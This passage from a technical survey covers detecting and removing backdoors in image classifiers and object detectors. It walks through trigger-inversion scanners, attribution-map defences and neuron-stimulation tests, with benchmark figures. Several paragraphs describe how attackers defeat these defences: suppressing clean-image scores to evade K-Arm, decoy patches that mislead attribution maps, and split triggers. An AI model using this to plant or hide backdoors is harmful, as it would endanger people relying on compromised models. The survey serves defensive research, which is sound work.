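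K-Arm makes two additions that matter as much as its scheduling. The first is a quick screening of classes on clean images. The attacker's training images carry the trigger and the target label but still show dogs, trucks or stop signs, so the network weakly associates those ordinary features with the target. The target's score is therefore often somewhat high even without a trigger. K-Arm keeps a class only if its score ranks in the top quarter for at least 65% of the clean images, and it applies a stricter version to pairs. On ImageNet, a photograph collection with 1,000 classes, this left about 20 candidate targets.

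The second addition is a symmetry check. In a clean TrojAI network, K-Arm found a small pattern that turned one traffic sign into another and resembled the symbol in the middle of the second sign. Such natural triggers tend to work in both directions because the two classes look alike, whereas a planted source-specific trigger usually works in only one. K-Arm therefore also searches from target to source, and is less likely to report a backdoor if that mask is small too. Ex-Ray, another method, makes a related comparison using the network's activations.

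K-Arm correctly classified 89%, 91% and 89% of the networks with patch triggers in TrojAI's second, third and fourth rounds as clean or backdoored. Without the symmetry check, it classified 75%, 79% and 80% correctly. TABOR's accuracy was 55 to 60%, partly because natural features caused so many false alarms. K-Arm took between 204 and 341 seconds per network, while Neural Cleanse and TABOR each took more than 30,000 seconds. Reese and colleagues put the reduction in scanning time at 62 to 99% compared with earlier inversion methods.

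K-Arm still looks for a small mask and reports a backdoor if the smallest one it finds is below a fixed size. Shen and colleagues left large triggers and image filters out of their study, but K-Arm's screening step may work on a somewhat wider range of triggers. In a small test on eight networks with Input-Aware backdoors, where the pattern changes with the image, screening alone identified all eight and raised no false alarms on clean networks. An attacker who knows about the screening can train the network to keep the target's score low on clean images. This reduced K-Arm's detection rate from 100% to 40% on ten CIFAR-10 networks, but it also reduced the networks' accuracy from 80.0% to 65.5%, which a buyer would probably notice.

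### Object detectors

An object detector draws a box around each object in a scene and labels it. A trigger can make the detector mislabel a car, miss it, report a car that isn't there, or draw the box in the wrong place. The defender therefore has to guess the target class, where to put the trigger and which box it should affect. A 300 × 300 image contains about two billion possible rectangles, so the defender can't try every combination.

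*ODSCAN* (Cheng, Shen and colleagues, 2024) reports that older scanners, including Neural Cleanse and TABOR, took about 50 hours per model on average in a TrojAI round with a limit of 10 minutes. The paper's own scanner took 430.8 seconds per model in a later round.

Most of the saving comes from how detectors work internally. SSD, a common detector, calculates 8,732 candidate boxes for every image and then discards all but about eight on average. ODSCAN works on the candidates before this step. When a box seems to move, one candidate's label has changed to background and another's has changed from background to an object. The defender can therefore treat a moved box as two label changes, which gradient descent can handle.

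ODSCAN first places random patches on or near objects and keeps the five pairs of source and target classes that respond most strongly. For each pair, it then searches for a trigger close to the object, since a patch far from it rarely has a consistent effect. The search starts by pushing all the nearby boxes towards the target class. After some steps, it gives more weight to the few boxes that respond more than the rest, so the defender doesn't have to know in advance which box the attacker chose.

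The mask must also fit inside a polygon, whose outline the search adjusts through eight numbers. This rules out the scattered specks that an ordinary mask search often produces. ODSCAN reports a backdoor only if the trigger works on at least 60% of images and the detector is at least 80% confident in the wrong answer. It uses the confidence threshold because patches that fool clean detectors tend to produce less confident errors.

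Across two TrojAI rounds, ODSCAN classified 94.7% of models correctly, compared with 58.1% for Neural Cleanse and 61.9% for TABOR. It did much worse when other researchers tested it later. *Detecting Backdoors in Object Detection via Pre-NMS Prediction Distribution Shift* (2026) reports that ODSCAN scored exactly 50%, no better than chance, in every configuration of three "scene-level" attacks. On 360 further models, in tests of attacks that made objects appear, disappear or change label, its mean AUC was 0.58. AUC measures how well a detector ranks backdoored models above clean ones, and 0.5 is chance. Cheng and colleagues had reported good results on similar attacks, so ODSCAN's accuracy may depend a lot on the models and data.

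### Why a working pattern may not be the planted one

A search for a trigger always ends with some pattern, even in a clean network. Guo and colleagues point out that gradient descent will reach a local optimum, a pattern that no slight change improves, whichever class the defender tests. This can cause a false alarm if the network is clean. In a backdoored network, it can lead the defender to the wrong class, or to a pattern for the right class that barely overlaps with the planted trigger.

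*Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models* (2020) describes Neural Cleanse as a search for the smallest adversarial patch, one computed to cause an error on any image it covers. Clean networks have adversarial patches too, so the method works only if theirs are large and planted triggers are small. This is often true but not guaranteed. *Pick your Poison* (2023) shows a reconstructed pattern that worked almost perfectly on an unpoisoned class. On CIFAR-10, the pattern for "airplane" looked like an airplane. The search can also get stuck before it finds a simple planted patch, the kind of trigger it was designed to find.

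*Gradient Shaping* (Zhu, Tang and colleagues, 2023) found that gradient search succeeds because most existing attacks plant backdoors that respond to many variations of the trigger, and that an attacker can narrow this range without weakening the attack. A wide range makes it easier to find a pattern that works, but makes the search less likely to stop at the exact trigger the attacker used.

Wang and colleagues compared the planted and reconstructed triggers in their six networks. Every reconstructed trigger worked on more than 97.5% of images.

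| Network | Attack | Size of planted mask | Size of reconstructed mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | BadNets | 16 | 12.0 |
| German traffic signs | BadNets | 16 | 14.7 |
| Faces, 1,283 people | BadNets | 25 | 22.8 |
| Faces, 65 people | BadNets | 576 | 171.1 |
| Faces, 2,622 people | TrojanNN, square | 3,481 | 311.2 |
| Faces, 2,622 people | TrojanNN, watermark | 3,598 | 574.2 |

In the BadNets networks, the reconstructed triggers were in the same place as the planted ones and looked roughly similar, though some pixels were missing and the colours were off. The penalty on size removes any pixel the backdoor doesn't need, and the network may never have learned the trigger's exact shape. In the TrojanNN networks, the reconstructed triggers were in a different part of the image and looked nothing like the planted ones. TrojanNN ties the target label to particular neurons, and the search had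 found a much smaller trigger that set off the same backdoor.

The difference may not matter to a defender who is only deciding whether to reject the network, but it matters for repairs. Wang and colleagues stamped the reconstructed triggers on clean images, kept the correct labels and trained the networks a little further. On the traffic signs, this reduced the planted trigger's success rate from 97.4% to 0.14%. The same amount of training on unstamped images only reduced it to 95.7%, so the reconstructed trigger was close enough to the real one for the repair to work.

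They also tried removing the neurons that responded most to the reconstructed trigger. In the TrojanNN network with the square, removing 30% of the neurons in one layer cut the reconstructed trigger's success rate to 10.1%, but the planted square still worked 87.3% of the time. A defender who could test only with the reconstructed trigger would have concluded that the backdoor was mostly gone.

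## Marking the trigger in a suspect image with attribution maps

Trigger inversion searches a huge space of possible patterns. A defender who has a suspect image, such as a photograph of a stop sign that the model labelled as a speed-limit sign, only has to work out where the trigger might be in that image. The usual tool is an attribution map, which scores each region of an image by how much it contributed to the label. Software usually displays the scores as a heat map, with the highest in red.

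### How Grad-CAM computes a heat map

Many backdoor defences use an attribution method called Grad-CAM. Abad and colleagues point out that its predecessor, class activation mapping, required changes to the network's layers that severely reduced accuracy. Grad-CAM leaves the network unchanged and uses the activations of one convolutional layer, usually the last. Each channel in that layer is a small grid of one filter's responses.

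The defender picks a class *c*, normally the one the network chose, and calculates the gradient of that class's score with respect to every activation in the layer. A gradient is the rate at which the score would change if the activation rose slightly. The average gradient over a channel's grid becomes the channel's weight, and the map is the weighted sum of the grids:

$$w_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial f_c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad M = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k w_k A^k\Big)$$

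Here $A^k$ is the grid of channel *k*, *Z* is the number of cells in it, and $f_c$ is the network's score for class *c*. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, which leaves only the regions that count towards the class. The last step stretches the grid to the size of the image.

Suppose a layer has two channels, each a 2 × 2 grid. One responds to yellow squares and has the value 8 in the bottom right cell and 0 elsewhere. The other responds to red paint and has the values 5 and 4 in the top row and 1 and 0 in the bottom row. For the class "speed limit", the average gradients are 0.5 for the yellow channel and −0.2 for the red one. The weighted sum is −1.0 and −0.8 in the top row, and −0.2 and 4.0 in the bottom row. ReLU sets the negative values to 0, so the map marks only the bottom right cell, where the sticker is.

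Grad-CAM maps are coarse. In ResNet-50, a common convolutional network, the last convolutional layer has a 7 × 7 grid for a 224 × 224 pixel image, so each cell covers 32 × 32 pixels. Other methods calculate a gradient for every pixel, which gives finer but often noisier maps. Unlike activation patching, Grad-CAM doesn't change the activations, so a high score is only a prediction that changing the region would change the label, and it can be wrong.

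### Pasting or erasing the marked region

*Xplain* (Kumari, Pegoraro and colleagues, 2024) describes two defences that use Grad-CAM to choose a region and then test it. One of them, SentiNet, pastes the region onto other images and rejects the suspect image if they get the same wrong label. If pasting a piece of a stop sign onto images of yield signs and pedestrian crossings changes their label to "speed limit", that piece controls the label. An ordinary object can sometimes do this too. For example, a dog's face pasted onto a photograph of a truck may well produce the label "dog". The defender therefore needs to know how often pasting regions from clean images gives other images their labels.

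Februus instead erases the region by covering it with a neutral colour, then restores the picture and classifies it again, so the system can keep working during an attack. Both defences are causal tests on pixels, and both rely on the map. If the map misses the sticker, SentiNet pastes a harmless piece of the sign, Februus erases a harmless piece, and the attack succeeds.

STRIP, another defence for running models, superimposes other pictures on the suspect image and measures how much the network's output varies. A clean stop sign usually becomes hard to recognise under other pictures, so the network spreads its probability over several classes. If the image has a trigger that survives the blending, the network keeps predicting the target class. STRIP measures the spread by entropy, which is 0 bits if one class has all the probability and 2 bits if four classes share it equally. Low entropy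 suggests a trigger, but STRIP doesn't produce a map showing where it is.

*AntidoteRT* (Usman, Sun and colleagues, 2022) tested STRIP on networks with a white square in the corner as the trigger. STRIP caught 89.1% of triggered CIFAR-10 images and 54.3% of triggered digits, but none of the triggered German traffic signs. It flagged no clean traffic signs either, so the threshold may have been wrong for that network. STRIP also caught none of the images from an attack called DFST, which restyles the whole photograph to look as if it was taken at sunset, probably because superimposing another picture disrupts a trigger like that.

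### Maps of hidden triggers in transformers and convolutional networks

Subramanya, Saha and colleagues (2022) made the most detailed measurements of whether attribution maps find a trigger patch, in *Backdoor Attacks on Vision Transformers*. They used a clean-label attack in which the trigger never appears in the training data. The attacker takes a photograph of the target class and changes its pixels slightly, until its activations in a pretrained network resemble those of a source-class image with the trigger pasted on. For each of ten pairs of source and target classes, they added 600 such images to ImageNet, about 0.05% of the data, and retrained only the network's last layer.

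They then pasted the 30 × 30 trigger on test images of the source class and made a map for the label the network predicted. As a defence, they put a black square the size of the trigger over the point where the map was highest. They measured localisation by intersection over union (IoU), the area shared by the black square and the trigger divided by the total area they cover. Two squares of equal size that share 64% of their area have an IoU of 0.47.

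| Network | Type | IoU with trigger | ASR before blocking | ASR after blocking | Clean accuracy before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | Convolutional | 0.19 | 55.0% | 49.0% | 71.6%, 59.0% |
| ResNet18 | Convolutional | 0.07 | 41.8% | 42.6% | 66.7%, 55.4% |
| ResNet50 | Convolutional | 0.04 | 34.8% | 37.2% | 73.9%, 63.5% |
| ViT-Base | Transformer | 0.47 | 61.4% | 16.4% | 79.0%, 76.9% |
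| PatchConv | Transformer | 0.27 | 38.4% | 14.4% | 80.3%, 76.0% |
| CaiT | Transformer | 0.66 | 83.9% | 31.0% | 85.3%, 74.2% |

Blocking worked much better on the transformers than on the convolutional networks. It often restored the correct label on the transformers. ViT-Base classified 21.4% of triggered images correctly before blocking and 66% afterwards. On the convolutional networks, the black square mostly missed the trigger and did little to stop the attack. It also lowered their accuracy on clean images by 10 points or more. The defender has to guess the trigger's size, but almost all squares between 10 and 70 pixels wide reduced the attack success rate, and the trigger's true size worked best.

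Subramanya and colleagues attribute the difference to the architecture, because three kinds of map all failed on ResNet18. But they used a different method for the transformers, GradRollout, which multiplies the attention weights by their gradients and so can't run on a convolutional network. The comparison therefore doesn't separate the effect of the network type from that of the map type. Attack strength may also matter. Within each type of network, those with higher attack success rates also had higher IoU, and there is little reason to expect a map for the predicted label to mark the trigger on images where the attack failed. Attack strength can't explain the whole difference, though, since the attack worked more often on VGG16 than on PatchConv and the map for VGG16 was still worse. The researchers also saw convolutional maps miss the patch on images where the attack had succeeded.

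The hidden-trigger attack may be especially hard for Grad-CAM because the convolutional layers stayed frozen, so no filter could learn the patch. In an ordinary poisoned network, training can produce filters that respond to the trigger, like the neurons Gu and colleagues found in their traffic-sign network. With ordinary patch triggers in small convolutional networks, a related method, Grad-CAM++, marked the white square well enough for Usman and colleagues to erase it.

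### Earlier layers and finer maps

Grad-CAM can use any convolutional layer, and the last one may not be the best for finding a small trigger. In *Explainability Matters*, Nwadike, Miyawaki and colleagues (2021) planted a backdoor in the convolutional network DenseNet-121, using a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays. They added the trigger, a few black pixels, to 40% of the training images. For one X-ray, they compared maps from the last layer and a middle layer, with and without the trigger, at three points during training.

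In the last layer, adding the trigger moved the hot area from the lungs towards the breastbone, where the trigger was. The middle layer marked the trigger more tightly, most noticeably early in training. Both layers had grids of the same size, so the improvement didn't come from smaller cells. Nwadike and colleagues suggest that a few black pixels are a low-level feature, which earlier layers represent better. This is plausible, but the evidence is one image judged by eye. The researchers also note that they didn't examine triggers placed where a radiologist would expect signs of disease, and a hot spot there would not look suspicious.

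### More visible triggers are not easier to mark

*Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attribution Methods* (Yang, Akhtar and colleagues, 2024) uses backdoors to test attribution methods in general. Attribution maps are usually hard to check because nobody knows which pixels the network relied on. In a backdoored network, the researchers know that the trigger caused the label. Their benchmark, BackX, compares nine methods on CIFAR-10, German traffic signs and ImageNet. The main trigger is a watermark blended into the image, and some tests use the SSBA attack, whose faint noise differs from image to image.

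BackX measures trigger recall, the share of the trigger's pixels that are among the map's highest-scoring pixels. If a trigger covers 100 pixels of a 1,000-pixel image, and the top 10% of the map includes 60 trigger pixels, the recall is 60%. A random map would average 10%. BackX also replaces the highest-scoring pixels with the pixels at the same positions in a clean copy of the image, and measures how often the attack still works.

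Methods that score individual pixels generally did better than Grad-CAM. Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies a Grad-CAM map by pixel-level gradients, did considerably better than Grad-CAM alone on all three datasets. Yang and colleagues also tracked the scores of the target class and the true class separately, because changing the image can suppress one wrong answer without restoring the right one. Every method was better at lowering the target class's score than at restoring the true class's score.

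Yang and colleagues varied the watermark's strength from faint to opaque and found that making it more visible did not improve trigger recall. They suggest that a clear trigger is easy to learn, so training doesn't have to tune the weights to it as closely. Another explanation is that the network relied on the faint watermark about as much as on the clear one. On CIFAR-10, the attack worked 99.3% of the time at a strength of 0.1 and 100% from 0.5 upwards. An attribution map is supposed to measure how much the network uses a pixel, which need not depend on how easily a person can see it. Varying the poisoning rate between 0.1% and 10% also made little difference.

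These results depend partly on how the maps are computed. Pixel-level gradients located the trigger better when the researchers ignored their signs, and some methods changed noticeably depending on whether they used the network's raw class scores or its probabilities. BackX also has the advantage of being able to replace suspect pixels with the original ones, whereas a defender has to black them out or invent a replacement.

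### Comparing a misclassified image with others

A single map shows everything that contributed to a label, including ordinary features and noise. Comparing maps from several images can cancel out some of these. AntidoteRT, the method of Usman and colleagues, starts with a correctly labeled test set that contains some triggered images. The defender doesn't have to know which ones, since most of a backdoored network's mistakes will be on triggered images.

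AntidoteRT uses a decision tree to find rules that separate misclassified images from correctly classified ones. A rule might require one neuron in the last hidden layer to be above 3.1 and another to be below 0.5. AntidoteRT averages the Grad-CAM++ maps of all the misclassified images that satisfy a rule and scales the average so that its values add up to 1. It then subtracts a similar average for the correctly classified images. The middle of a traffic sign scores highly in both averages and mostly cancels out, but a corner that matters only in the misclassified images keeps its high score. When a new image satisfies the rule, AntidoteRT sets the high-scoring pixels to zero and classifies the image again.

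After this repair, the network correctly labelled 93.5% of triggered traffic signs, 85.8% of triggered digits and 62.3% of triggered CIFAR-10 images. These results required many examples of the attack, including 1,250 triggered digits. With only 50, accuracy on triggered digits fell to 31.0%. A similar cut reduced accuracy less for traffic signs and CIFAR-10, to 70.6% and 47.8%. AntidoteRT also erases the same pixels in every image that satisfies a rule, so an attacker could probably defeat it by putting the sticker in different places.

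Liu, Reiter and Gong (2024), in *Mudjacking*, need only two images. They deal with large pretrained networks that turn an image into a list of numbers, called a feature vector, on which customers build their own classifiers. The provider of such a network can't make a map for the wrong label, because the label comes from the customer's classifier. In Mudjacking, the customer sends the provider a misclassified image $x_b$ and a correctly classified image $x_r$ of the same class. The two should have similar feature vectors, so the provider looks for the pixels in $x_b$ that do most to increase

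$$1 - \mathrm{sim}\big(h(x_b), h(x_r)\big)$$

where *h* gives the feature vector and sim is the cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction. By default, Mudjacking covers one part of the misclassified image at a time and records how much this difference changes. It then uses 2-means, the algorithm from activation clustering, to divide the pixels into a high-scoring and a low-scoring group, and treats the high-scoring group as the trigger. Finally, the provider retrains the network so that pasting this trigger on clean images barely changes their feature vectors.

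The quality of the map affected the repair. Before retraining, a white square in the corner had an attack success rate of 99.8%. Retraining reduced this to 2.4% with a trigger found by covering parts of the image, and to 3.4% with one found by Grad-CAM. Two pixel-level gradient methods recovered only part of the square, and retraining with their results left the rate at 11.9% and 13.6%. Without the part of retraining that uses the recovered trigger, the rate was 26.5%. Grad-CAM did better here than the pixel-level gradients, which is roughly the opposite of the BackX result. This may be because a coarse map suits a solid square better than a watermark.

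Mudjacking always returns a "trigger", even for an ordinary mistake on a clean image, because 2-means clustering always makes two groups. In the one case Liu and colleagues report, retraining on such a false trigger only lowered accuracy on clean images from 76.5% to 76.3%.

### Saturated gradients and misleading patches

Gradients can be close to zero for the pixels that matter most, a problem called saturation. Suppose someone gradually fades a trigger into an image. The probability of the target class rises steadily, reaches 1 when the trigger is a quarter visible, and stays there. Once the trigger is fully visible, making it slightly stronger or weaker doesn't change the probability, so the gradient at its pixels is zero and a plain gradient map leaves them blank.

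Integrated gradients, another attribution method, reduces the problem by averaging gradients along a path from a baseline image *x'*, often completely black, to the real image *x*:

$$s_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f_c\big(x' + a(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,da$$

In the example, the gradient with respect to the trigger's strength is 4 over the first quarter of the path and 0 over the rest. The average is 1, so the trigger gets full credit for the rise in probability. In a real network, the gradients on the flat part of the path are not exactly zero, and Kumari and colleagues found that they add noise to the map.

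The scores also depend on the baseline image. The factor $x_i - x'_i$ is zero wherever a pixel has the same value in the input and the baseline, so a black trigger scores zero against a black baseline, however strongly it affects the label. Integrated gradients with the usual black baseline would miss the black pixels that Nwadike and colleagues used as a trigger on X-rays.

Xplain, a modified version of integrated gradients, adds random noise at each step of the path to keep the gradients from flattening out. It also adds the baseline a second time, and Kumari and colleagues say this makes the method independent of the choice of baseline. That seems too strong, because their formula keeps the factor $x_i - x'_i$, so a black trigger on a black baseline would still score zero.

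Kumari and colleagues' experiments with decoys show how an attacker could mislead an attribution map. They trained a network on correctly labelled images containing a decoy patch, and on images containing both the decoy and the real trigger, labelled with the target class. The network learned to ignore the decoy, which by itself produced the target label only 0.02% of the time, compared with 98.35% for the real trigger. When an image contained both patches, integrated gradients and three of its variants gave the decoy too much weight, so a defence like Februus could erase the decoy and leave the real trigger in place. The researchers report that Xplain did not overweight the decoy, but they judged this by looking at the maps and give no localisation score.

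In another network, two patches activated the backdoor only when they appeared together. Either one alone produced the target label in less than 4% of images, and the two together did so in 98.9%. If the map marks only one of the patches, SentiNet should have trouble, because pasting that patch onto other images would rarely produce the target label. Februus might still succeed, because erasing either patch should stop the attack. An attacker could create both kinds of backdoor just by adding images to the training set.

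### When there is no triggered image or no region to mark

All these methods need an image that contains the trigger, and a defender checking a new model doesn't have one. But attribution can also help judge a whole model. SRI International, one of the research teams in the TrojAI programme, developed a detector that looks for anomalies in a model's attention and attribution patterns. In the programme's final report, Reese and colleagues group this detector with the trigger-inversion methods.

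A distributed trigger has no patch to paste elsewhere, and erasing every pixel it affects would erase the picture. BackX found that pixel-level maps could help undo SSBA's faint noise, but only by restoring pixels from the clean original.

Usman and colleagues tested AntidoteRT, without access to clean originals, on the sunset attack, whose trigger is not confined to a particular region of the image. After AntidoteRT masked the marked pixels, the network correctly labelled only 4.6% of the triggered images. Ignoring the pixels and guessing the true label from the activations raised this to about 20%. Rules based on neurons in the last hidden layer still detected 88.3% of the triggered images, so the trigger clearly affected the network's internal activations.

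## Exposing a backdoor by stimulating, swapping and constraining neurons

AntidoteRT could only learn its neuron rules from images that carried the trigger. A defender who has just the model and some clean images can instead overwrite activations and watch the output. Researchers have developed most tests of this kind for convolutional networks. Some tests raise one neuron's activation at a time or swap activations between images. Others reconstruct a trigger, as Neural Cleanse does, but limit how the trigger can change the activations.

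### Raising one neuron at a time

Liu, Lee and colleagues (2019) based their scanner, Artificial Brain Stimulation (ABS), on electrical brain stimulation, in which a researcher passes a current through part of a brain and observes the reaction. ABS runs the network on a clean image and records the activations. It then varies one neuron, holding the others in the same layer at their recorded values, and recalculates the later layers each time. This gives a curve for each class, showing how the class's score depends on that neuron.

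In the paper's example, a neuron has the value 20 on a clean image, and the score for "car" is 0.1. The trigger raises the neuron to 70, which raises the score to 1.2 and changes the label to "car". ABS doesn't have the trigger, but it finds the same peak in the score by setting the neuron to 70 itself. The trigger has to work on almost any image, so the peak should appear whichever image the scan starts from. ABS can therefore work with one clean image per class.

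Ordinary neurons can raise a class's score too. A neuron that responds to wings might raise both "airplane" and "bird", or raise "airplane" on some images only. ABS therefore finds each class's smallest rise across the images, and scores the neuron by the gap between the largest and second-largest of these. If a neuron's smallest rises are 9 for "airplane" and 8 for "bird", its score is 1. If another neuron's are 7 for "airplane" and 1 for the next-highest class, its score is 6, so it ranks higher. ABS keeps the ten neurons with the highest scores.

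For each of these, ABS searches for a pattern of pixels that excites the neuron. The search minimises

$$w_1 D - w_2\, a_n(x') + w_3 \sum_i m_i - w_4\, \mathrm{SSIM}(x, x')$$

where $a_n(x')$ is the neuron's activation on the altered image, *D* is the change in the other neurons of the layer, and *m* is the mask. SSIM is a standard measure of how similar two images look. The term *D* helps to separate compromised neurons from ordinary ones. In a clean network, pixels that excite a wing neuron usually excite several related neurons as well, so the search can't raise it alone. Liu and colleagues argue that a compromised neuron is easier to isolate, because the trigger must work regardless of what else is in the picture. Finally, ABS stamps the pattern on clean images that it left out of the search and measures how many change to the suspected class.

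ABS can also reconstruct simple colour filters, such as those on Instagram. For these, it searches for a formula that recalculates each pixel from its own value and the highest, lowest and average values around it, rather than searching for a mask and pattern.

Liu and colleagues scanned 177 backdoored networks and 144 clean ones. For most kinds of backdoored network, the reconstructed trigger worked on 90 to 100% of images. The lowest result was 77%, on a traffic-sign detector whose clean version scored 5%. The highest score for a clean network was 80%, on CIFAR-10, where one pattern that caused images to be classified as "deer" looked like antlers.

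The triggers in the main experiment covered about 6% of the image. Given one image per class, Neural Cleanse found the right target in 7 to 27% of the CIFAR-10 networks with pixel triggers. With the whole training set, it did so in 60 to 73% of them, but in only 17 to 33% of networks with colour-filter triggers. The paper compares these figures with 97 to 100% for ABS. ABS probably does have an advantage, but its figure is the average success rate of its reconstructed triggers, not a share of networks.

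The researchers also scanned 30 face-analysis networks from a public collection. ABS found a pattern that made one age-estimation network label 88.1% of 1,000 test photographs as showing people aged 25 to 32. For the other age networks, the rate was no higher than 57%. The network may have a backdoor or may just be badly trained. The rate for one gender network was 85.9%, but this is weaker evidence of a backdoor because other gender networks reached up to 83% and there are only two classes.

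### Swapping activations between two classes

The antler pattern is a natural trigger, and ABS can't distinguish it from a planted one by its success rate. *EX-RAY* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) therefore added a check for use after a scanner has found a candidate trigger. The check tests whether the trigger acts through the features that already separate the two classes. If a pattern turns hummingbirds into juncos by adding a junco's beak, it exploits an ordinary difference between the birds.

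Ex-Ray splits the network at a late layer, where *g* computes the activations and *h* turns them into a label. Let $x_V$ be an image of the victim class *V*, which the trigger changes, and let $x_T$ be an image of the target class *T*. A mask *M* holds a number between 0 and 1 for each channel, saying how much of its activation to swap. Ex-Ray looks for the smallest mask that meets two conditions:

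$$h\big((1-M)*g(x_V) + M*g(x_T)\big) = T$$

$$h\big((1-M)*g(x_T) + M*g(x_V)\big) = V$$

Copying the channels marked by the mask from the target image into the victim image must change the victim image's label to *T*, and copying them the other way must change the target image's label to *V*. Such a mask always exists, because swapping every channel meets both conditions. The search starts with the mask that selects every channel and shrinks it. When there are several images of each class, the search pairs them at random and looks for one mask that meets both conditions for every pair.

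Suppose a layer has five channels, and the network outputs *T* whenever channel 3 minus channel 5 plus 1 is above zero. On the victim image, channel 3 is 0 and channel 5 is 4, which gives −3. On the target image, these channels are 6 and 0, which gives 7.

| Channels swapped | Victim image | Target image |
|---|---|---|
| None | −3, label *V* | 7, label *T* |
| 3 | 3, label *T* | 1, label *T* |
| 5 | 1, label *T* | 3, label *T* |
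| 3 and 5 | 7, label *T* | −3, label *V* |

Swapping either channel alone flips the victim image, but flipping both images requires swapping both channels. A one-directional search could return channel 3 on one run and channel 5 on another, and the defender would wrongly conclude that different features were involved. Liu and colleagues saw this in a clean network, where two one-directional masks shared only one entry, while the two-directional masks shared many.

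Ex-Ray computes one mask, $M_1$, for the victim and target classes, and another, $M_2$, for victim images with and without the candidate trigger. It calls the trigger natural if

$$\sum \min(M_1, M_2) > \beta \cdot \min\left(\sum M_1, \sum M_2\right)$$

where the minimum on the left compares the masks channel by channel and β is a threshold. In the example, $M_1$ is (0, 0, 1, 0, 1). If a trigger gives $M_2$ = (0, 0, 1, 0, 0.8), the overlap is 1.8, which is all of the smaller mask, so the trigger is natural. If it gives (1, 0, 0.2, 0, 0), the overlap is 0.2 out of 1.2, or 17%, and the trigger looks planted. Two masks may differ by chance, so Ex-Ray also tries each mask in the other's place. It still calls the trigger natural if more than 80% of the labels flip as they should in every direction.

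Ex-Ray raised the accuracy of ABS by 17 to 41 percentage points across networks from three TrojAI rounds and ImageNet. The gain was about 25 points for Neural Cleanse, and 2 to 15 points for a scanner from SRI, depending on whether that scanner kept its own trained classifier. Some of the starting accuracies were very low compared with the accuracy of calling every network clean.

| Scanner and networks | Correct without Ex-Ray | Correct with Ex-Ray | Calling every network clean |
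|---|---|---|---|
| ABS, round 2, patch triggers | 71.0% | 88.3% | 66.7% |
| ABS, round 4, patch triggers | 44.2% | 85.9% | 77.9% |
| Neural Cleanse, round 2 | 48.3% | 73.2% | 66.7% |
| SRI without its classifier, round 2 | 53.6% | 68.5% | 66.7% |
| SRI with its classifier, round 2 | 85.8% | 88.2% | 52.0% |

Liu and colleagues let ABS search for large triggers so that it would miss few backdoors, leaving Ex-Ray to remove the many false alarms. In round 2, Ex-Ray cut the false alarms on 552 clean networks from 218 to 19. It also dismissed some planted triggers as natural, so the number of backdoored networks caught fell from 254 to 198 out of 276. On TrojAI's hidden test networks, with settings tuned on the public ones, ABS alone had AUCs of 0.74, 0.82 and 0.55 in rounds 2, 3 and 4, and adding Ex-Ray raised the AUC to about 0.90 in each round.

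Swapping also worked better than comparing activations. On the round 2 patches, Ex-Ray classified triggers with 88.3% accuracy, against 78.2% for classifying them by the distance between activations. A natural trigger should bring the activations close to those of the target class, but the distance was 0.74 for a natural trigger in one clean network and 0.59 for a planted trigger in a backdoored network. This distance weights all channels equally, including those that don't affect the choice between the two classes.

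Ex-Ray can help a scanner detect more kinds of backdoor by making large search limits practical, though it doesn't find triggers itself. In one attack, the trigger is a combination of two ordinary objects, such as a car and an airplane that together make the network classify an image as a bird. With a limit large enough to catch all five networks backdoored this way, ABS also flagged all 20 clean ones. Ex-Ray reduced the false alarms to four and kept all five detections. It had similar results on small sets of networks whose triggers were reflections in glass or patches that never appear in the training data.

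The comparison can go wrong if a planted trigger resembles the target class. In one TrojAI network, the trigger was a red polygon and the target sign had a red border, so Ex-Ray classified the trigger as natural. The comparison can also go wrong if two classes are nearly identical, because almost any small disturbance may then flip the label. If the disturbance looks like neither class, Ex-Ray wrongly classifies it as a planted trigger.

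### Constraining the trigger by its effect on activations

ABS and Ex-Ray change activations after choosing a neuron or a candidate trigger. Activations can also guide the search for the trigger itself. In *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers*, Wang and colleagues introduced FeatureRE, which relies on an observation about six kinds of attack. The trigger pushes certain activations to nearly the same values on every image, and the network then predicts the target class whatever the other activations are. In a layer with four activations, a trigger might always set the second to 5 and the fourth to 3 while the others vary. The points that satisfy this form a flat region of activation space, which the paper calls a hyperplane:

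$$H = \{a : m*a = m*p\}$$

Here *a* is the list of activations, *m* marks the ones that the trigger controls, and *p* holds their values.

FeatureRE splits the network at its last convolutional layer. Let *A* be the part that computes activations and *B* the part that turns them into class probabilities. A small network, *F*, learns to alter images, and FeatureRE trains it together with the mask to minimise

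$$\sum_{x \in X} \ell\Big(c,\ B\big((1-m)*A(x) + m*p\big)\Big)$$

where *c* is the suspected target class and *p* is the average of $A(F(x))$ over the clean images. Three constraints apply. The altered image $F(x)$ must stay close to the original, the marked activations must hardly vary from one altered image to the next, and the mask may cover at most 5% of the activations.

The formula includes an internal intervention, in which FeatureRE inserts the marked activations from altered images into the activations of clean images. It reports a backdoor if this changes the label of more than 80% of the images to class *c*. Because *F* can change each image differently, it can imitate triggers that no single mask and pattern describes. Wang and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 with 20 backdoored and 20 clean networks for each attack, so chance accuracy is 50%.

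| Trigger | K-Arm | ABS | FeatureRE |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets patch | 100% | 95% | 98% |
| Colour filter | 50% | 83% | 93% |
| WaNet warp | 73% | 78% | 93% |
| Input-Aware, varies by image | 55% | 58% | 95% |

FeatureRE averaged 93% across the datasets. It did better than a pixel search on filters, warps and image-dependent patterns, but slightly worse on patches. The K-Arm figures may somewhat understate that method's performance. Its screening step did well on Input-Aware networks in Shen and colleagues' own small test, but here the scanner detected only 2 of 20.

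Wang, Mei and colleagues (2023), in *UNICORN*, kept the mask and pattern but let the search choose the kind of space in which to apply them:

$$x' = \phi^{-1}\big((1-m)*\phi(x) + m*d\big)$$

The function φ rewrites the image in another form, and $\phi^{-1}$ turns it back into pixels. If φ leaves the image as it is, the formula describes an ordinary patch. If the trigger is a faint set of vertical stripes across the whole picture, a mask over pixels would have to cover everything. But if φ describes the picture as a sum of waves, the stripes are one wave, and a tiny mask is enough. The right form isn't known in advance, so UNICORN trains one neural network to act as φ and another as its inverse.

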